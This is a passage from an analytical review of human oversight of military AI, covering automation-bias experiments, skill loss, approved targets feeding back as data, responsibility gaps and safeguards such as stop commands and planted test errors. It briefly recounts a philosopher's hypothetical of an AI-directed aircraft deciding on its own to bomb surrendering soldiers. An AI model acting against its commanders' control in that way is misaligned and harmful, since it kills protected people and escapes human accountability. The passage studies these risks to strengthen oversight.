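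An explanation can also be true and still mislead. "This man has changed phones three times and belongs to the same chat group as a known fighter" may be accurate in every detail and describe a civilian. An officer who saw only a score might have asked for more evidence, but the explanation looks like more evidence even though it repeats what produced the score. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people check the output independently.

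### Labels that soldiers ignored

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a simpler form of advice, the labels that image-recognition software puts on a screen. Their participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in one round and 27 in another. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a person appeared and took out a weapon or a harmless object, and the gunner had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

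The labels had no statistically significant effect. With clear footage, participants decided correctly 79% of the time when the label was right and 76% when it was wrong. The researchers then blurred and darkened the footage for the second round, expecting people to need the labels more. In that round, participants decided correctly 69% of the time with right labels and 72% with wrong ones.

The object a person held did affect participants' decisions. In the researchers' model, when a person in military clothing appeared in clear footage with a wrong label, the chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held an oddly shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. At that rate, participants would shoot about two in three people holding the camera. The researchers write that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, but this figure suggests that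 they were too quick to fire. It also makes it more worrying that correct labels did not help on average, since they could have prevented many of these mistakes.

With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The second round had 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label, so even a difference of 12 percentage points between two kinds could have been due to chance. After the blurred clips, participants also said more often that the labels had affected them, for better or worse. In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, the same team argues that researchers should stop assuming that people always give a machine's output some weight. The warning is reasonable, but the study has too little data to show that people give the output no weight.

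Participants' comments suggest one reason for the result. Many said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a wrong one. As many kinds of clip had wrong labels as had right ones, so most participants would have noticed a wrong label early. Several also said that the clips were slow and that they felt no urgency.

### What officers report about their trust

Two other studies rely on what people say. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to descriptions of a system whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their answers. The officers trusted an AI more when it had non-lethal uses, was precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They also wanted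 it to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compared a robot with a human as an adviser on ethical military decisions. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following its advice blindly.

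Both studies show that people in these settings have thoughtful views about AI, but neither shows that people act on those views. Few people would describe themselves as following a machine blindly. Holbrook's participants, who usually deferred to the machine, might well have said they had reconsidered and changed their minds. Lushenko's officers were also considering strategic decisions, which leave more time for thought than a list of targets does. If oversight makes officers trust a system more, even poor oversight may have that effect.

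### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies calculate the rate of changed answers differently. Horowitz and Kahn divide changed answers by all answers that received advice, while Holbrook and colleagues count only answers the robot disagreed with. Random advice disagrees with people about half the time, and people in Holbrook's experiments almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed. Doubling Horowitz and Kahn's figures from the aircraft tests therefore makes them roughly comparable to Holbrook's.

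| Participants | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 67% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 58% |
| Horowitz and Kahn, adults in nine countries | about 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets | about 28% |

The aircraft figures combine human and AI advisers. The general public deferred to the advice nearly half the time in one experiment and somewhat more than half the time in the other, so the two results do not conflict much. The cadets deferred much less often, and they were also much better at the task.

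The Israeli result is also compatible with these figures. Holbrook's participants never received advice from a person, so nobody knows whether they would have deferred to a human partner even more. In the nine-country survey, a human analyst described as extensively tested changed more answers than any other adviser. Someone who trusts a machine a great deal and a human officer slightly more would show automation bias in Holbrook's experiment and algorithm aversion in the Israeli one.

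The most important remaining difference seems to be whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants could not, because the symbol they had to remember was gone. The Australians could see the object on the screen, so they trusted their own judgment and ignored the label, even when they had misjudged the object. People also lose trust quickly when they can discover errors in the advice, as the Australians' comments show, but hidden errors don't reduce their trust. Much of reviewing a target list resembles Holbrook's task, because an officer who looks at a name and a score cannot see whether the man is a fighter, and may never find out.

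Time pressure explains less of people's deference to machine advice than one might expect. Holbrook's participants gave way the most, even though they had no time limit. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

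Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious about a machine's advice to kill. The Israeli personnel were most sceptical of the software when many civilians might die, and Holbrook's participants were reluctant to reclassify a civilian as an enemy. But the stakes in both experiments were imaginary. A real commander also risks soldiers' lives by refusing a strike, which could make the commander more willing to follow the machine's advice.

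Whether people form a judgement before or after they get the advice may also matter. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard the adviser. This probably makes them more likely to defend it, and it reminds them that they have their own opinion. An officer who reviews a target list usually sees the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which people overrelied on the AI less when they were made to think harder, for example by deliberating before they saw its advice. No study here tested the same military task in both orders.

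### Conditions that no experiment has reproduced

The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, and the Australians about 20 on their session. None of the participants worked a night shift, had used the system for months, or had a superior demanding more targets. They could refuse the machine's advice without explaining themselves to anyone.

The advice was also far worse than an armed force would accept from its software. Experimenters make it wrong about half the time to get enough trials with wrong advice. The regression on the cadets and civilians used 870 such trials. With software that errs 2% of the time, collecting that many would take 43,500 trials, or 4,350 people doing ten each. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy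 varies. Experiments with poor advice may therefore underestimate how often reviewers would miss a good system's rare mistakes.

The experiments also don't include orders from commanders. If a commander tells staff to accept a list without checking each name, or allows too little time to check it, wrong targets will get through even if every reviewer is properly sceptical. Kahn and colleagues note that this would be a decision by the organisation, not automation bias in an individual. The Israeli finding of aversion and the reports of 20-second approvals can therefore both be true. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing such effects in laboratory experiments with whole teams, in which one person could order the others to trust the machine and they would have to decide whether to object.

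## How long use changes skill, attention and norms

Experiments on machine advice last minutes, but an officer may work with the same software for years. In that time, officers may check reliable software less and lose skills they no longer practise. The targets they approve may go back into the software as data and make it look more accurate than it is. An armed force may also come to regard a smaller human role as adequate control.

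Researchers have studied lapses of attention and loss of skill mainly in industry, aviation and medicine. The long-term evidence on armed forces is mostly case histories like the Patriot's. The risk that approved targets are fed back as data is theoretical. The evidence on changing standards comes from documents and conversations.

### Checking a reliable machine less

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) warned that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

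Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. An officer who has to answer the radio, write reports and review targets will tend to spend less time on whichever task seems to need it least.

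Less checking can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose reviewers check some of the software's proposals, chosen at random. The share of proposals that are wrong and still get through is

residual error = machine error × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught when checked)

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 proposals. Reviewers check 90% of the old software's proposals but only 20% of the improved software's, and they catch 80% of the errors in the proposals they check.

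| | Old software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 40 |
| Proposals checked | 900 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 72 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 28 | 34 |
| Residual error | 2.8% | 3.4% |

The software makes 60% fewer errors, but more errors get through review. To let through no more than before, the reviewers would have to check 37.5% of the proposals.

The reviewers would probably not notice the problem. The number of errors they find has fallen from 72 to 6, so the software seems much better, which gives them a reason to check even less. An armed force that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would record this drop as a large improvement.

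Checking less is sometimes reasonable, though. If the improved software had an error rate below 2.8%, fewer errors would get through than before even if nobody checked anything. Reviewers can also concentrate on doubtful cases. If the 200 proposals they check contain half of the 40 errors, they catch 16 and 24 get through, which is fewer than with the old software. But they need a way to tell which cases are doubtful, and the software's own confidence figure can be a poor guide.

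Checking also takes effort that people could use elsewhere. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Skills that people stop using

The calculation assumes that reviewers keep catching the same share of errors in the proposals they check. If lack of practice cut that share from 80% to 40%, checking 90% of the improved software's proposals would let 26 errors through instead of 11.

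Bainbridge expected operators to lose manual and mental skills. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for years may have become a beginner again. This matters most in an emergency, when the automatic system has failed and the operator needs more skill than usual.

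Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen with target lists. Analysts may learn to recognize a weak target file by building files by hand, so successors who have only approved the software's proposals may lack that skill.

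Operators also need to know what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and human judgment, treats aviation as the best-established case of skill loss. It cites 2014 work by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The finding on manual skills is more encouraging than Bainbridge's account, but the decline in the other skills is worrying for target review, which consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking.

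Medicine offers more direct measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. Hospitals can compare how often doctors find growths unaided before and after a period of using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that found a marked decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found none in Norway.

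| Doctors | Examinations with a growth found, before using AI | Same, without AI after using it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The studies counted slightly different growths, so it is safer to compare the changes than the levels. The rise among the less experienced Norwegians disappears after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and reason for the examination.

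The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish figures are compatible with a fall as small as 1.6 percentage points, and the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall as large as about five points. The Polish study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the decline. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. That makes their result a weak test of whether reliance erodes skill.

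A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and also found no decline in their unaided work. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, doctors who were already good at finding growths improved, while the weaker ones did not change. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

Skill loss is therefore possible but not inevitable. The better results may not carry over to targeting, partly because AI in colonoscopy points to something the doctor can examine on the screen and may learn from. An officer learns very little from a score beside a man's name, and may never find out whether it was right.

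Staff may also fail to recognise that they are losing skills. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff who used AI to plan radiation treatment described near-misses they had not previously linked to fading skills. One physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes doubting their own judgement "even when I disagree". When colleagues raised the risk, an administrator replied that it would be hard to convince people "when we're 15% faster". Commanders who need more targets could easily give the same reply. The hospital evidence consists of personal accounts, so it cannot show how much skill anyone lost.

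Comparing people's skill before and after they use software can hide the loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing people's unaided decisions after a period of machine help with the decisions they would have made if they had never received it. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers who work without software improve from 70% to 80% correct over a year. Another group also starts at 70%, uses the software for a year, and then scores 75% without it. The second group seems to have learned something, but it scores five points lower than it would have if it had never used the software. To measure this loss, an armed force would need to keep some officers working without the software, which it may be unwilling to do during a war.

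### Approved targets that return as data

Suppose an armed force records every approved target as a confirmed one and uses these records to assess the software. In the example above, reviewers reject only 6 of the improved software's 1,000 proposals, so its recorded accuracy would be 99.4%, although its true accuracy is 96%. If the reviewers stopped checking and approved every proposal, the recorded accuracy would rise to 100%.

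The damage would be greater if developers also used the records to train the next version. The 34 civilians whom reviewers had wrongly approved would enter the training data as fighters. They would be the kind of people the software already tended to mistake for fighters, perhaps civil defence workers or men who change phones often. The next version would learn to score such people higher, and reviewers who trusted the scores would approve more of them. Fighters whom the software had never proposed would not appear in the records, so nobody would learn that it had missed them.

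Killing a man who was wrongly listed as a fighter may not expose the mistake. If staff count him as a fighter because his name was on the list, his death seems to confirm that the list was right. Unless someone counts the dead civilians, which the Israeli army reportedly seldom did in Gaza, there may be no evidence that the list was wrong.

This is an inference about how such software could learn, not a finding about an armed force. The civil defence workers in Lavender's training data are not an example, because its developers reportedly put them there themselves.

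Bode (2026), in notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, recommends that users compare the software's output with other data and intelligence. Bode expects this to protect their skills and expose errors. But the comparison works only if the other source is independent. If a second database copied a name from the first, the two will match even if the name is wrong.

### What an armed force comes to regard as normal

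States can agree that people must control weapons without agreeing how much control is enough. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) argues that armed forces have been settling this question through how they design and use weapons. Some norms are written into treaties or declarations, but others are unspoken ideas of what is appropriate, which can form without public discussion.

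Air defence is Bode's main example. About 89 states operate such systems, many of which give a supervisor only seconds to act. As armed forces keep buying these systems and training crews to use them, a few seconds of supervision becomes the usual meaning of human control. Bode's earlier article, *Practice based and public deliberative normativity*, found that this reduced role had come to count as "appropriate" and "normal". Participants in the UN's public debate had ignored the practice, distanced themselves from it or approved of it, but had not scrutinised it.

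It can be hard for outsiders to object to a practice when they don't know what it is. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering weapon, to attack militias without human supervision in March 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully controls the weapon's missions. Yet before the report, STM had advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Whether its use in Libya set a precedent for autonomous attack depends on whether the panel or STM is right.

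People also cite existing practice as a reason not to demand more control, as Horowitz does in objecting to "meaningful human control". Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that requiring human control has never been standard practice when people delegate tasks to machines. Kahn gives a good example of why it shouldn't always be required. According to the Navy's manual, the pilot of an F/A-18 being catapulted from an aircraft carrier should try to "remain out of the loop", because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

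The example shows that less direct control can be safer, but a catapult launch is an unusually favourable case. Unlike most attacks, launches are much alike, and everyone on deck can see at once whether one worked. That a practice is old also proves only that armed forces accepted it, as they did the Patriot's automatic mode.

The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* reports that Bode's evidence comes from public documents, informal conversations and comparisons with similar civilian technology, and that major failures often prompted people to speak more openly. Such sources can establish how systems work and what crews do, but they are weaker evidence of what armed forces think is adequate, since forces may keep an arrangement they dislike for lack of a better one. Standards can also become stricter, as they did when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from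 firing without its approval.

Public opinion seems to have only partly followed military practice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. People were more willing to accept uses that kept a person involved, but those are the uses in which human control can shrink unannounced. A single survey cannot show whether opposition is growing or fading.

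### Thinking in the system's terms

The political theorist Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that long use of AI-enabled weapons changes how people make moral decisions. Schwarz thinks the user becomes one part of a larger system of sensors, software and screens, which influences what the user notices and which choices seem available. This differs from the usual view that a weapon is a tool and its user decides what to do with it.

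On this account, the software can work only with what it can label and count. It recognises a chair or a bird fairly well but has much more trouble with friendship, enmity or culture. It presents its results as predictions that call for quick action. People under time pressure tend to rely on automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence, and they readily treat a machine whose workings they cannot see as an expert. An officer may therefore get used to asking whether a score is high enough and stop asking whether this person should be killed at all. The procedure leaves no room for mercy or pity. Schwarz fears that people's capacity for moral judgment will "atrophy" without use.

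Schwarz also argues that an operator who knows a commander's prejudices may recognise an unjust order and challenge it, but usually cannot tell whether prejudice in the training data has affected a machine's recommendation.

Some of what officers said about Gaza fits this argument, such as B.'s remark about adding nothing as a human. But the officer who had put about 1,200 names into a tracking system later had doubts about it, and several others described the process to journalists to criticise it. These officers seem to have worked on the system's terms without losing the ability to judge it. The quotas and thresholds set by their commanders also narrowed their choices, along with the software.

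The rest of Schwarz's evidence is indirect, and the claim that moral judgment decays with use is, for now, a theory. Schwarz cites a 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to recognise a lorry's trailer against a bright sky and its driver, who was relying on the car, did not brake. One crash cannot show how drivers' attention changes over months. Schwarz also cites a master's thesis that found military personnel attributed a kind of mind to autonomous weapons, but people can do that and still make sound moral decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues name "moral deskilling" as a risk of military AI, but their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, which was too short to detect it.

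Schwarz concedes that training and long experience with a system might overcome these problems, but argues that frequent software updates prevent operators from learning how it behaves. Kahn is more hopeful, because armed forces have unusual control over how they train people and test equipment. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than young civilians did, which is some evidence that people can learn to match their trust to a machine's reliability, though training may not have been the cause. Some doctors in Okumura's study improved at unaided work, a further sign that long use can strengthen a skill.

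The kind of training matters, though, as the Patriot crews' mistakes in unscripted tests showed. Bainbridge had warned that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has foreseen, so operators need practice in solving unfamiliar problems as well as following procedures. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

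## Safeguards in the weapon and in its use

Most proposed safeguards take effect before launch. Once a weapon is in flight, jamming can cut its link to the operator, and its speed can leave the operator too little time to veto an attack. These safeguards therefore preserve human control only if limits set before launch count as control.

### Can limits set in advance count as control?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control a weapon even if nobody can recall it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do it, Wood holds that the soldier has willed every one of those attacks. In the same way, a person who sets an office thermostat to 72 °F controls the temperature without approving each change. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which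 people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which they take part when it fires. Wood thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. The campaign group Article 36 demanded control over each individual attack, which Wood thinks would ban missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". With a "will-offloading" system, the person adopts the machine's judgment. Wood's main example is the decision-support system. An officer who defers to its proposals may approve every strike without controlling any of them, while someone launching an autonomous weapon has to consider beforehand what it might hit. A person in the loop can thus have less control than a person out of it. The reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza fit this well. But the difference depends more on how people use a system than on what kind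 of system it is. Wood accepts that good design and training can help officers think for themselves. A commander can also copy a search area from a software proposal without thinking, and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

Wood requires that users know the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, that they act in good faith, and that the weapon not go on learning in the field. But Wood uses "control" very broadly. Someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, Wood says, though negligently. In another of Wood's examples, a soldier knows that a weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank and launches it anyway, with some precautions. Wood says the soldier has meaningful control even if the weapon kills the driver. These examples help establish who is to blame, but they don't show that the soldier could have protected the driver, and such protection is much of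 what people want from human control.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes a case in which nobody seems to be to blame. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers could not predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commander did not order the killing and could not control the machine's decision. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. This problem is known as the responsibility gap. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but too young to bear the blame. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be able to answer for each death in war.

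Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it, and they think the same applies to machines. Their argument is convincing as long as the danger was foreseeable. Sparrow also concedes that existing autonomous weapons are more like long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will land off target. Nothing known about the drones in Ukraine suggests that they have reasons of their own, so Sparrow's responsibility gap hardly applies to them.

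Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap, which they explain by comparing a weapon to a bridge. An engineer designs and builds the bridge to the legally required standard, a public official inspects the work, and drivers obey the posted weight limit. The driver is to blame if a 7-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for 5 tons, but perhaps nobody is if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. Similarly, everyone involved with a weapon could do their job properly and it might still kill one civilian for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller would accept this only if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if engineers have made that risk as low as they can. Checking the first condition requires counting the civilians killed by the weapon and by soldiers, which armed forces often fail to do.

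Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises an objection that fits present weapons better. The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a category of target rather than a particular victim. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it is unlikely to face prosecution. This may well be right about prosecutions. It proves less about control, because a gunner who shells a trench doesn't choose a particular victim either. But the gunner knows roughly where and when the shell will land, while the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know where or when it will strike, or what will trigger the strike.

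The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that before users switch on a weapon, they must assess every strike it might make, over its whole area and the whole time it is active. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. Advance limits therefore give a commander real control if the commander can go through everything the weapon might hit and explain why each attack would be acceptable. This is feasible for a gun firing at missiles over open sea, where there are few things it might hit. Nobody could do it for a weapon searching farmland for nine hours, so a commander who uses one that way is mostly accepting a risk.

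By this test, the operators in Zaporizhzhia had little control over who died. They are still responsible, because anyone who sends an explosive drone between apartment buildings can foresee that it may crash near people.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes a stricter view than Wood's. It proposes banning weapons with nobody in or on the loop, allowing some that a person supervises, and using collective responsibility to close the responsibility gap. A ban makes sense if commanders cannot be trusted to keep their limits narrow. Sharing responsibility among developers, commanders and operators also fits how such attacks come about, but each needs to know beforehand what they will answer for, or they can all blame one another.

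### Limits on target, area, time and number

Narrow limits compensate for two weaknesses described earlier: the operator no longer picks the target, and a trained recogniser makes mistakes that are hard to foresee. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) argues that every system's autonomy has bounds. The useful question is how tight they are.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A tank will still be a military object when the weapon arrives, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by then. The ICRC would also ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger, because a soldier can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

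Current practice suggests that such limits are workable. The ICRC's 2025 paper reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly in places without civilians or behind barriers that keep civilians out. A person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the great exception. Armies have used them with far fewer restrictions and with terrible results for civilians. This is fairly good evidence that limits help, but most of the weapons with a good record defend ships, vehicles or bases, so it does not show that the same limits would make a drone that hunts for targets safe.

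These safeguards have considerable drawbacks. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack a farmhouse that enemy troops were firing from, or a civilian lorry full of ammunition. Restricting weapons to a smaller area and a shorter search also means that more of them return or destroy themselves without finding a target.

An armed force can narrow the target profile by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that radar wrongly matches 2% of civilian vehicles and a microphone wrongly matches 10%. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly match only 0.2%. The weapon will also recognise fewer tanks, 81% if each sensor correctly matches 90%, but that may be acceptable. Sensor errors are often not independent, however. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. A bulldozer is metal, loud and heavy, so it might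 wrongly match on all three sensors every time. The user would then have to keep the weapon away from building sites or add a camera.

Limiting the number of attacks gives some protection when copies of the same software fail together. If fog causes the software to misidentify every target, 40 weapons launched at once could make 40 mistaken attacks. A unit that launches four and checks the results before sending the rest can stop after at most four mistaken attacks, but the delay gives the enemy time to scatter.

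Commanders can set all these limits so wide that they hardly restrict the weapon, as in "armoured vehicles, within 100 km, for 24 hours". Physical limits are harder to loosen. As Wood points out, a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Buyers who want dependable limits should therefore have some of them built into the weapon's fuel capacity and warhead, which an officer cannot change from a menu.

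### Stop commands and broken links

A stop command lets the operator respond to changes after launch, such as a ceasefire or a family appearing on the road, which limits set in advance do not. To use it well, the operator needs a picture of the target, enough time, a working link and an understanding of what the controls do. The officer who unintentionally released a missile at an F/A-18 in 2003 by readying the Patriot launchers lacked that understanding. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by Wood, calls for weapons that give "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

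When jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, the most useful distinction is whether a person has already chosen the target. Suppose 100 piloted drones take off and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. Pilots had already marked targets for 45 of those 60. There are three possible rules for the 60 drones.

| Rule after losing the link | Attacks that go ahead | Attacks on targets a person chose |
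|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 40 | 40 |
| Continue only to a marked target | 85 | 85 |
| Continue, or search if no target is marked | 100 | 85 |

The middle rule prevents 15 attacks, and a human still chooses the target in all the others. That seems a good trade-off. But if the enemy jams the drones much earlier, and only 5 of the 60 have a marked target, it prevents 55 attacks. The commander will then be under much more pressure to let the drones search. This case for the middle rule is based on reasoning, because people can seldom observe what jammed weapons do.

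Aborting can be dangerous too. A drone that destroys itself over a town may kill people, and one that flies home may lead the enemy to its crew. A safe setting has to specify where the drone goes and whether it disarms its warhead. The enemy can also jam drones just to make them abort.

A stop button offers little protection if one operator has to watch 30 drones on one screen. Just Security warns that displays that hide uncertainty or restrict the override make intervention "more symbolic than substantive". An armed force could test whether its operators can intervene by ordering them to stop randomly chosen attacks during exercises and recording how many they stop in time.

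### Testing before use and after updates

Tests are supposed to reveal a recogniser's mistakes before the weapon is used. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that laboratory results mean little without information about who will use the weapon and in what setting. The ICRC likewise wants tests in "realistic and variable operational environments".

Writers disagree about how predictable a weapon must be. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to firing blind. Wood answers such worries by arguing that a soldier controls the grenade he throws, although its fragments also scatter unpredictably. The comparison holds only in part. Engineers can measure how fragments scatter, and the pattern changes little from place to place. A trained recogniser's errors, by contrast, may all involve one kind of lorry,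 and an enemy can cause more of them. Still, the ICRC's standard, read strictly, might exclude every trained recogniser, since even the developers cannot fully explain how one works. A more practical rule would require that users can predict how the weapon behaves in the conditions in which it has been tested, and that they use it only in those conditions.

An update makes this harder, because the new version has little or no record. Just Security expects commanders to oversee updates and further tests, and to obtain a new legal review if a system has changed substantially. But waiting for tests can also do harm. Suppose the old version makes mistakes in 5% of attacks, the update would reduce this to 1%, and a unit makes 200 attacks with the old version during a week of testing. The delay causes eight extra mistakes. If the update would instead raise the rate to 10%, the delay prevents ten.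 The commander does not yet know which is true, but can limit the damage by using the new version first where there are no civilians or friendly troops.

The procedure can become meaningless if developers tune the software on the same tests they later use to approve it, or if officials call a complete retraining a minor update.

### What reviewers see, and when they see it

People who review proposed targets need to know where the information came from and how old it is. Knowing the source would have helped the senior Israeli commanders whose reports are said not to have distinguished software findings from human ones. A visible date might also have helped in Minab, if an outdated record was the problem there.

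They also need to know how far to trust the software's figures. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) imagines a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence, when the enemy has only put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Devitt suggests showing uncertainty as a range. For example, if analysts checked ten similar proposals and nine were right, the display could show "60% to 98%", whereas 900 right out of 1,000 could give "88% to 92%". Both records average 90%, but the first deserves much more caution.

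Such a range is based on past cases, so it will be misleading if fog or a new decoy has changed the conditions. Devitt doubts that software can reliably detect when its own output has become untrustworthy. Ranges also take time to read. Devitt cites research in which information about uncertainty could delay decisions, although people became faster after practising with it.

Explanations made Israeli personnel consider the software's proposals more thoughtfully, but other research found that some explanations increase misplaced trust. Sources that agree can also mislead if one copied from another, so the display should group sources by their origin. This requires someone to record the origin first.

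Reviewers could also judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. Wood argues that advice given first frames everything the person thinks afterwards. An experiment on planning meals supports this order, but no experiment described earlier tested it on a military task. It takes extra time, and it is less effective in target review if reviewers see only files that the software proposed, because they then know its answer before they open the first one.

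Staff could solve this by mixing in invented files that the software would not propose. If 25 of every 125 files are invented, they take up a fifth of the reviewers' time, but staff can identify a reviewer who approves everything because that reviewer will approve all 25. Without such a check, reviewers may learn to enter "valid" just to make the software's score appear.

### Planted errors and training

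Invented files can also measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose staff plant 50 wrong targets among 1,000 real proposals. The reviewers catch 8 of the 50, or 16%, and also find 6 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 6 are about 16% of the total, so there were about 38 real errors and the reviewers missed about 32. With only 50 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the true total could easily be between 20 and 70. In the previous section's example of improved software, reviewers who caught only 6 errors had reason to think the software was nearly perfect, and planted errors would have corrected that impression.

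Regular planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since they would no longer go weeks without finding a mistake. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from targeting. Someone might attack a planted target, so staff should use places that do not exist and block the planted files from reaching any weapon.

The measure is useless if the planted errors are too easy to spot. A reviewer who rejects a tank located in the middle of a lake may still approve a farmer as a target because he often changes phones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the invented files by their format, or hear from a colleague when the test is.

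Operators of autonomous weapons need similar practice. Devitt proposes slowing down very fast systems in simulation, so that commanders can work through each decision, and speeding up slow ones, such as underwater drones on long patrols, so that people stay attentive. The Patriot crews' experience supports such training if it includes surprises, because scripted drills left them unprepared for anything outside the script. But the training takes experienced people away from a front that is short of them.

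The two sides of the debate are close on this point. Wood makes competence a condition of control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a campaign that wants binding rules, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key part of control.

### Caps on targets per reviewer

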